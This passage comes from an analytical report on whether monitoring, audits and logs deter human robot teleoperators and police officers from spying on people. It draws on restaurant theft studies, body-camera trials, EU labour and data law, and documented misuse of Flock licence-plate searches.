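This is the best evidence here that monitoring can deter people without many dismissals, but the effect was modest. The software was designed to flag only thefts too obvious for a waiter to defend, and almost four-fifths of those thefts continued. Some waiters may have switched to tricks that the software didn't recognise. But weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7 per cent, which could mean that much more theft stopped than the software had ever flagged. It could also mean that waiters who stole less worked harder for tips. The published version of *Cleaning House* also considers the possibility that staff felt more closely watched in general.

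If knowing about the audits reduced abuse by 22 per cent in the example fleet, the operator who abuses 48 sessions a year would abuse about 37. That is slightly more than the 35 he would abuse if a 2 per cent audit caught him and a warning always worked. Deterrence would also begin at once and protect customers whose sessions nobody reviews. But the 22 per cent figure comes from waiters who steal money, and they can earn some of it honestly instead. An operator who wants to watch a particular woman has no such substitute, so the figure is only a rough guide.

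### Police officers with cameras

A police body camera resembles a robot's session recording more closely than a till does, because it films what the worker sees, the worker knows about it, and hardly anybody watches the result. Most American police agencies never review the vast majority of their footage, according to *Unprofessionalism declined when Colo. PD used AI to review bodycams*.

Early results were encouraging. According to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, the most commonly cited study of body cameras was long a 2012 experiment in Rialto, California. For a year, 54 officers wore cameras on shifts that researchers chose at random. Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without, and complaints fell by nearly 90% from the year before. The numbers are small, and because the same officers worked both kinds of shift,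 habits they formed with the camera may have lasted when it was off.

Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock's *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* reports on a much larger trial in Washington DC, which assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and none to another 1,035. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others, so most officers evidently followed their assignment. The trial found no statistically significant effect on use of force, complaints or arrests for disorderly conduct. The best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 97 to a rise of about 245.

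The cameras may have made no difference because officers stopped noticing them, and an operator whose every shift is on video would probably get used to it too. Or Washington may already have had so many security cameras and bystanders' phones that one more camera added nothing. In that case recording could deter robot operators more than it did police, because nobody else is filming what an operator looks at. Yokum and colleagues checked this second explanation by looking at uses of force at night, when there are fewer other cameras, and still found no effect.

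The Lab @ DC, the city's research team, adds that years of reform may have left little misconduct to reduce. The cameras may also have influenced officers who didn't wear them, since about a third of calls involved officers both with and without cameras. But the two groups behaved alike before and after the cameras arrived, and neither changed noticeably.

The trial also measured behaviour unlike an operator's. An officer who uses force often decides in seconds, facing an angry person. An operator who reads a bank statement is alone and has time to think, so he is more likely to consider whether somebody will see the recording. The Washington result shows that a company shouldn't expect recording alone to change behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that recording can't deter spying.

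Elsewhere the results vary. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a US Justice Department page that rates such programmes, lists one trial in which police officers with cameras received fewer complaints and reported less force. Complaints also fell for officers without cameras in the same districts, compared with officers in other districts, as one would expect if colleagues influenced each other. The same page rates Milwaukee's programme as ineffective. Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* suggests that the mixed results may partly reflect how little of the footage departments can review.

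Automatic review makes it possible to test that idea. In Aurora, Colorado, software from the company Truleo analysed every minute of police officers' body-camera footage. According to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*, outside researchers found that profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57 per cent among 220 officers over six months. The city let the $250,000 contract lapse before the result became public.

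The software rated the recorded words but not their tone, so an officer could improve his score by being contemptuous in polite language. Similarly, if an operator found out that the monitor flags a still picture, he could read a letter by moving the camera slowly across it.

Randomised trials of automated review of body-camera footage at two large American police agencies had positive but mixed results. Substandard conduct became rarer at the agency under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform, while officers at the other, which had no outside oversight, more often behaved in a highly professional way. The agencies differ in too many other respects to show that oversight explains the different results, but it is at least plausible that officers take a review more seriously when somebody outside the department may ask about it. Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation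 of automated body worn camera review technology* describes a further randomised trial at three Arizona agencies.

### The likelihood of punishment and its severity

People seem to care more about the likelihood of punishment than its severity, at least for offences that resemble office misconduct. A purely calculating operator would respond to the likelihood multiplied by the severity, so doubling either would deter him equally. On that reasoning, a company might be tempted to review very few recordings and threaten severe penalties.

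Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, surveyed staff at a Taiwanese hospital and analysed 303 replies. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with statements about punishment, computer monitoring and their own intention to follow the privacy rules. Belief that the hospital monitored staff predicted this intention slightly better than belief that punishment was certain, and much better than belief that it was severe (standardised coefficients of 0.41, 0.36 and 0.16). Belief that punishment was certain made less difference to intention when staff thought monitoring was heavy.

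The survey is weak evidence, though. It recorded what people said they would do, and few hospital employees will admit on a questionnaire, even an anonymous one, that they plan to snoop. The hospital gave questionnaires to departments that were willing to take part. The two beliefs were also hard to separate. One statement meant to measure severity was "My hospital disciplines employees who break EMR privacy rules" (EMR stands for electronic medical records), which is at least as much about certainty. Answers on the two scales had a correlation of 0.71. Kuo and colleagues do cite a review of many deterrence studies that also found certainty more important, especially for white-collar offences.

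The restaurants suggest a practical reason for this. A manager who must fire a waiter over a stolen drink may prefer to ignore the report, so a harsher penalty can make punishment less likely. A robot company could instead question an operator about the first unexplained detour, retrain him after the second, and remove him immediately for watching someone undress. Operators would more readily believe in penalties that their supervisors are willing to impose.

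Operators may know that a log exists but not expect anyone to read it. Police officers have misused searches that were logged, and later learned that someone did read the logs. A company can make the risk of being caught more believable by telling operators each month how many sessions it reviewed, how many questions it asked and how many people lost their access, without naming them. If it reviewed no sessions, operators will probably work that out whether or not it tells them.

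### How monitoring can make people behave worse

Thiel and colleagues argue in *Stripped of Agency* (2023) that surveillance can encourage the conduct it is meant to prevent. In their survey of American employees, those who were monitored admitted to more rule-breaking, such as taking unapproved breaks or working slowly on purpose. In an experiment, people told they were under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat on a task. The researchers propose that people who feel watched hand responsibility for their behaviour to whoever is watching. An operator might reason that if the company minded him looking around the room, its software would stop him.

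The survey result may arise because employers monitor people more closely where misconduct is already common. The experiment avoids that problem, but its participants weren't risking a job they depended on. Flagged theft fell in the restaurants, where staff were risking such a job. Thiel and colleagues also found that the harmful effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly, which fits the call-centre experiment.

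*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes a field experiment in which monitoring had mixed effects. The researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some students' work for mistakes. They also recorded punctuality and theft, which were not part of the checks. Monitoring improved the work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. Monitored students were substantially less punctual whatever the penalties. Monitoring made no difference to theft, and 10 per cent of the students stole.

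Checking one kind of conduct did not improve another, which is worrying for a robot company. An operator who knows that the company measures how long he points the camera at a person may be careful about that and still photograph his screen. If the company also uses session recordings to time his folding, he may decide that the whole system exists to get more work out of him and feel less obliged to respect it.

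Pay can also influence misconduct. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) warn in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* that monitoring and strict punishment can reduce productivity and harm morale. In their call-centre experiment, paying employees by their rank against one another led to cheating and sabotage, and an unexpected bonus reduced this misconduct. Better pay is unlikely to stop a voyeuristic operator, but ranking operators by speed would give them a reason to disregard closed rooms and privacy settings.

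### What monitoring takes from operators

An operator under full recording has little privacy at work. The company stores six hours a day of his hand movements, mistakes and pauses, and perhaps anything he says into the microphone. A supervisor can replay any of it, including his worst moments. By contrast, the physicians who resented patients' access lists did most of their work unrecorded. Kuo and colleagues cite research linking electronic performance monitoring to worse attitudes towards the job and less confidence in one's own ability, and they recommend monitoring in the least intrusive way possible.

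European data-protection law allows a company to record operators but limits how. The company needs a legal basis, and consent will rarely qualify, because employees who fear for their jobs can't refuse freely. The company would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in protecting customers, and would have to show that this outweighs the intrusion. It must also tell operators what it records and why, collect no more than it needs, and carry out a formal assessment when the risk to them is high, as it probably is when the company films every minute of a shift. If it records sessions to detect spying, it can't simply start using the recordings to rank operators by how fast they fold laundry.

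National rules can go further. In Germany, an elected works council has a say over any technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Such a council would want to know about false alarms and retention periods, so negotiating with it may also help employees feel fairly treated, and monitoring seems to work better when they do.

The EU's Platform Work Directive adds stricter rules for companies that organise paid work through apps or websites and use automated systems to monitor or direct it. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive was not written with household robots in mind, but it might well cover a robot company that lets customers order sessions and uses software to assign them to operators, even if the operators are employees.

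Where the directive applies, the company may not process data about operators' emotional or psychological state, record their private conversations or collect data while they are off duty. Some of the safeguards discussed earlier would need to change. The directive forbids platforms from identifying a worker by comparing his biometric data with a database of many people, so the company couldn't search all 200 movement profiles to find out who wore the headset. Its preamble allows for checking one person against his own profile, which would be enough to confirm that whoever signed in as K7 is K7.

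A person must also make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an operator's account. Software could probably still refuse a connection that has no booking, because that blocks a session without affecting the account, but it couldn't lock the operator out for the rest of the week. An operator who loses his account must get written reasons and can ask for a review, to which the company must reply within two weeks. These rules would delay the company only slightly in a clear case, since a person can suspend the account first and hold the review afterwards. In a doubtful case, the operator's explanation may show that he had a harmless reason for what he did, such as looking for a sock.

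### Operators who work alone, abroad or for a contractor

All these experiments took place where managers and staff shared an employer and usually a building. An operator who works from home has no colleague or supervisor nearby who might see his screen. Kuo and colleagues cite research in which monitoring deterred remote workers less than those at a central site, and attribute this to the remote workers being less monitored. A robot operator is an unusual remote worker because nearly everything he does passes through the company's systems, so the recording can be as complete at home as in an office.

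However, the company can't see what happens around the operator's headset. To stop a home worker from photographing his display, it would have to film his living room, which would invade his own household's privacy. It would do better to reserve bedroom and bathroom sessions for operators in a supervised office and give home workers less sensitive jobs.

Distance also reduces the punishment an operator can expect. The ADT technician went to prison because he committed his crimes in Texas, where prosecutors could reach him. An operator in another country may reasonably think that the worst he faces is dismissal. If the likelihood of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment, this weakens deterrence less than it might seem, as long as the company reviews foreign operators' sessions just as often and tells them about the reviews promptly. The company also needs reviewers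 who speak the operators' language, so that they can understand the operators' explanations.

When a contractor employs the operators, the robot company may detect abuse but leave the contractor to decide what to do about it. The contractor may want to keep a productive operator, or fear losing the contract if it admits to a problem. It could quietly move him to another client, where he would operate a different company's robots. To keep the threat of punishment credible, the robot company should hold the event log itself, question the operator directly, and reserve the right to withdraw his access without the contractor's agreement. It could also agree to continue the contract when the contractor reports abuse promptly, so that the contractor doesn't risk losing business by reporting it.

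Operators' legal rights don't depend only on where they work. EU data-protection law covers the staff records of a company established in the EU even when the operator works in Manila. If an American company has customers in France and operators in Mexico, the law would protect the customers' footage but probably not the company's recordings of its operators' movements. The Platform Work Directive covers only work done in the EU, but it requires member states to give people who work through an intermediary the same protection as those the platform engages directly. A company therefore can't avoid the directive merely by using a contractor in Poland.

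No one seems to have run such an experiment with operators of household robots. A company could do so by borrowing from the restaurant and call-centre studies. It would review the same share of sessions at every operator centre, announce the reviews at each centre on a randomly chosen date, and compare the abuse it found before and after each announcement. Operators would have to know from the start that they were being recorded, but the company could vary how much it told them about reviews.

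A random sample would find too little abuse for this to work. If the example fleet has four abusive sessions a day, reviewers watching 2 per cent of sessions will recognise about 20 a year. The company would need roughly 500 recognised cases to have a good chance of distinguishing a 22 per cent fall from chance, which would take about 25 years. If software scanned every session and reviewers confirmed 56 per cent of the abuse, the company could collect 500 cases in less than eight months. It would then have to check that abuse had fallen and that operators hadn't just learned to avoid the software. It could perhaps do this by having people watch a larger random sample for a few weeks before and after the change.

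## Police licence-plate searches as a test of these measures

Police searches of licence-plate records are the nearest thing to a full-scale trial of logging. Flock, an Atlanta company, sells roadside cameras that photograph every passing plate, and Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) puts their number in the United States at more than 100,000. An officer can enter a plate without a warrant and see where and when the cameras recorded the car. Flock told the Washington Post that it has 140,000 active users (the Post's investigation appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*). It logs their searches under their names. A Flock spokesperson says in The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* that nobody can change those logs afterwards.

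Police misuse of licence-plate searches resembles what customers might fear from a robot operator, because somebody with authorised access uses it to watch a person for private reasons, usually without her knowledge. But police officers carry guns and can arrest people, so a woman who suspects one of them may be afraid to complain to his colleagues. A plate search leaves a line of text, while a robot session might leave half an hour of video. Many police logs are public records that journalists and drivers can obtain, whereas a robot company's logs are private.

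Officers can also look up almost any car, while an operator mostly sees the homes the company assigns to him. The plate searches are therefore better evidence about unbooked connections and searches of stored footage than about an operator who reads a letter during an approved session.

### Counting the known cases

In August 2026 the Post reported that authorities had charged at least 50 officers with misusing licence-plate readers or accused them of it. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system. In 26 cases, police or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Within about a week the Post had confirmed more than a dozen further cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

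The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, keeps a longer count. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) contained 197 incidents in early September, but these include misread plates and unauthorised data sharing between agencies. The firm's narrower list, *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, had 90 entries by November. The latest concerns a former sheriff's deputy in Indian River County, Florida, whom police had already arrested for stalking. He now faces further charges for allegedly using Flock to look up several women dozens of times. Most entries are accusations, though some officers have pleaded guilty or no contest and a California jury convicted one.

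A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number". Forty-six out of 140,000 users is about one in 3,000, but this counts only officers who were caught. The rate at a single agency can be much higher. In Hall County, Georgia, at least seven deputies have resigned or lost their jobs amid investigations into Flock misuse, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *2 metro Atlanta agencies promise new Flock rules amid misuse findings* (2026). The sheriff's office had given 124 people access, so this is about one in 18 users, although one of the seven may have had no access herself and asked a colleague to search on her behalf.

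Hall County isn't typical either, because it made the news for its abuses. The example fleet's 200 operators would include about 11 abusers at Hall County's ratio, but probably none at the national ratio.

### Six hundred searches in Braselton

The police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta, broke up with a girlfriend in late 2023 but kept texting her about where she had been, sometimes within minutes. She put cameras around her home and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracker. In July 2024 he told her he had used a "Flock camera" and promised never to look again, according to texts she showed the Post. She believed he had looked her up only once.

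Months later she heard on the local news about Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs released under public-records laws. She entered her plate and found that he had searched for it hundreds of times over about 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m. He had made roughly 600 searches in total, including those for her teenage daughter's plate.

In August 2025 she asked for a restraining order. A judge refused, saying she had no evidence that the stalking was continuing, but suggested that she complain to the county sheriff. The sheriff's office referred the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, whose agents arrested the chief that November on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of a plate reader. He died in April 2026, before trial, so no court has tested the accusations.

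The log provided good evidence. It preserved the time of each search long after the plate images had presumably been deleted, since Flock deleted those after 30 days by default. But there is no sign that anyone at the department questioned the searches at the time. He averaged about 46 searches a month, so a rule that flagged any plate searched more than 20 times in a month would probably have exposed him early.

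Even then, someone independent would have had to receive the alert. In some towns, the police chief administers the department's Flock system. Investigators can also misuse the system. TMJ4's *Milwaukee police investigating second former officer for alleged misuse* reports that an audit after one officer's prosecution flagged a second employee. Prosecutors later charged an internal-affairs detective, who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock, with misusing it himself. A robot company would have the same weakness if its head of operations reviewed the alerts about his own connections.

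The woman in Braselton was also lucky that the chief told her what he was using and that his department's searches were on the website. The site holds logs from only a fraction of the agencies that use Flock, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona police access Flock’s national database for free, and with no contract*. A robot's owner would have no similar place to look unless the company gave her an access history.

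### Who found the abuse

The Institute for Justice says that internal investigations uncovered only a few of the stalking cases and that most emerged after victims complained. But in its entries on the cases, it seldom explains how they were discovered, and in many it mentions only "an investigation".

The table sorts the cases where the route is known. The second column covers the stalking list, and the third covers the database's entries on other personal or unspecified misuse, which include a few of the same officers. The route comes from the Post for Braselton, from Flock for five officers in Albany, Georgia, and from FOX 5 Atlanta's *Internal audit exposes Cherokee deputies misusing license plate readers* for two more.

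| How the misuse came to light | Stalking (90 entries) | Other personal misuse (about 90 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim or another member of the public | 7 | 2 |
| Journalist | 5 | 2 |
| Audit | 6 | 11 |
| Automatic flag | 0 | 5 |
| Something else, or not stated | 72 | About 70 |

Among the stalking cases where it is known how the misuse was discovered, audits found almost as many as victims did. The Institute may be relying on details in news reports that its summaries leave out, or its statement may fit the older cases better. Of the 17 cases found by audits, 15 date from May 2026 or later, just after Flock released a tool that automatically flags unusual searches. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that agencies mostly began finding misuse after that release. Some of the audits may therefore have started with an automatic flag, so the two rows probably overlap.

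The cases journalists found are especially awkward for the departments because the officers' own supervisors could have checked the same records. In Florida's Pinellas County, reporters noticed odd patterns in the search log, and police later arrested a deputy for allegedly searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of the Post's work, reports that the newspaper's investigation also led to two officers being disciplined, and that their departments had not carried out basic oversight.

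### What officers typed as a reason

Flock tells officers in its guides to give a detailed reason for each search, but they could enter almost anything. The Institute for Justice found through its lawsuit in Norfolk, Virginia, that the entries "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches there over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la". In Joplin, Missouri, a campaign group calculated that 85 per cent of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3 per cent had a link to a criminal case.

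The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that an officer in Indiana had searched more than 19,000 cameras and given "LMAO" as the reason, according to TechRadar's *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone’*. When the group asked police departments about such entries, some said they had counselled the officers, and one defended an officer who had typed "blah".

A plausible lie in the reason box is harder to spot than a joke. In Haines City, Florida, investigators say an officer searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times in under two years and sometimes gave the reason as "Drugs/Narcotics", according to FOX 13's *Flock adds new guardrails as police misuse of license plate readers*. He reportedly said he was trying to find out where his children were. A reviewer who saw one of those entries would have had no cause to doubt it, but the number of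 searches for the same car would have stood out.

A case number is a better safeguard because a supervisor can look up the case and see whether the car is connected to it. Someone still has to check, because an officer can copy the number of an unrelated case. In a robot company's log, the customer's booking serves the same purpose.

### Names and plates removed from shared logs

A police department that shares its cameras with others receives a "network audit", a log of other agencies' searches of those cameras. In December 2025 Flock cut back what these logs contain. Van Pelt (2025), in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, quotes a company email announcing that the logs would no longer include officers' names, the plates searched or the free-text reasons. Flock said this would protect investigations and officers.

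Van Pelt, who writes for Have I Been Flocked and campaigns against Flock, accuses the company of expunging a permanent record. His evidence supports the narrower claim that the information is missing from the copies other agencies receive. The searching officer's own department may still have the full entry. Flock may be right that nobody can alter the stored log, but a reader who gets a copy without names or plates can't tell who searched for whom, and tree-head proofs would not restore those details.

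The missing information also limits outside checks, because a driver can't find her own plate in a log that omits plates. The New Bedford Light's *Police chief recommends termination of 2 officers found to use Flock* reports that a Massachusetts city also appears to have removed the plates, search filters and case numbers from the data it gave reporters. A robot company that promises customers or auditors a complete log should therefore specify which details they will receive, and should not be able to remove any without their agreement.

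### From an optional tool to a compulsory one

Flock introduced Audit Assistance in April 2026. The software scans officers' searches for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or a burst of searches in the middle of the night, and notifies a supervisor. Flock keeps the exact criteria secret so that officers can't work around them. The software was optional, and by mid-August about a third of agencies had switched it on. Requiring case numbers, which agencies had been able to do since July 2025, was also optional.

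On 13 August, about a week after the Post's investigation appeared, Flock announced that it would make both compulsory. Scripps News gives the deadline as the end of 2026. Officers can skip the case number in an emergency, but the system flags the search for review. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told the Post that he had expected local lawmakers to require these features and had decided to stop waiting.

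Reports differ on a third change, automatic lockouts. Scripps News reported that the system would lock out any user it flagged until an administrator had reviewed the searches, but the Post reported on the same day that Flock was still considering this. By September, Flock was telling The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it required lockouts, the audit tool and case codes. Flock doesn't appear to have published how many agencies have each of these working.

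The changes also leave a lot of the oversight to the police. An administrator can dismiss a flag, and FOX 13 notes that the changes don't require agencies to audit their searches. Thirteen states require such audits by law, according to researchers at New York University.

### What the tool has found

Flock says in a July press release (Flock, 2026) that its Audit Assistance tool has led to investigations, dismissals and arrests, but it gives no totals. Its clearest example is Albany, Georgia, where it says the police department fired five officers after the tool flagged signs of misconduct. In Washington DC, the tool flagged one of two potential cases that police are investigating. The city's interim police chief says in FOX 5 DC's *DC Police investigate 2 potential cases of Flock camera misuse* that the tool flags activity for review, such as running one plate many times, and does not identify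 misuse by itself.

Two Georgia reviews flagged very different shares of searches. Atlanta audited 115,578 searches from 2026 and marked about 79, or 0.07 per cent, for further review, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (2026). Hall County reviewed 758 searches and called 85, or 11 per cent, anomalous or suspicious. Hall County may have started with searches that already looked doubtful or used a looser standard.

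At Atlanta's rate, the example robot fleet would get one or two flags a day, which a reviewer could clear in about half an hour. At Hall County's rate, it would get about 270 a day, which would take about 90 hours to review. Neither rate is enough to calculate the tool's precision, because neither agency had said how many of the marked searches were misuse. Since abuse is rare, most of Atlanta's 79 marked searches could be innocent.

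### Safeguards that worked, or logs that nobody read

Langley says that headlines about arrested officers are "the success of safeguards working". On this view, misuse is inevitable in any large police system, and departments can use Flock's logs to catch officers who would once have got away with it. The logs have helped prosecutors. In Greenfield, Indiana, a deputy faces more than 400 felony charges over an alleged 6,000 searches, which nobody could have counted without a log.

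Langley also said that the Braselton chief "was going to do this, one way or another". Police did misuse databases before Flock existed, and the Marshall Project recalls that a decade ago the Associated Press found hundreds of cases in which officers had looked up partners, neighbours or journalists. But an ordinary police database would not have shown the chief where his former girlfriend was driving, and he could hardly have followed her in person several hundred times.

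Critics reply that the abuse lasted too long for the safeguards to deserve much credit. In Katy, Texas, an officer allegedly tracked his former partner more than 2,000 times over 11 months. The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, said a deputy had searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, and it fired him only after a reporter asked about it. Hall County's sheriff partly blames Flock, which he says sold the system without tools for auditing it. Flock answers that it has had detailed audit logs since "Day 1". Both statements may be true, because a department can have a complete log but no practical way to find the suspicious searches among thousands of others.

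The critics have the stronger case on detecting misuse, at least before April 2026, but Flock has the stronger case on proving it. A former officer in Niceville, Florida, who pleaded no contest to stalking and other charges, told the Post that nearly everyone in his department misused the system and that audits were too rare. His chief said an audit had found only one offender. The former officer had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but if he really expected no audit, the log would have done little to deter him.

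### Abuse that nobody has counted

The total number of offenders is unknown, so the 50 known ones could be half of them or 1 per cent. Known cases rose quickly in the summer of 2026, but departments were also looking for them much harder. Nobody knows how many officers considered looking up an ex but decided against it because the search would be logged.

If flags become rarer once the tool is compulsory, that will also be hard to interpret, because officers may be behaving better or may have learned to avoid detection, for example by searching through a colleague. In Indianapolis, an officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, and in Hall County one deputy ran searches for another. Comparing agencies that switched the tool on voluntarily with those that didn't would also be misleading, because the volunteers may have been better run to begin with.

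Flock could do a better study with data it already has. It says it keeps its logs indefinitely, so it could run the tool on searches from before April 2026, much as researchers ran theft-detection software on restaurants' old sales records. It could then compare flagged searches at each agency before and after the agency started using the tool. Because agencies started on different dates, the comparison could help separate the tool's effect from that of the publicity in August. People would also need to check a random sample of searches the tool had not flagged. Flock doesn't appear to have published such a study.
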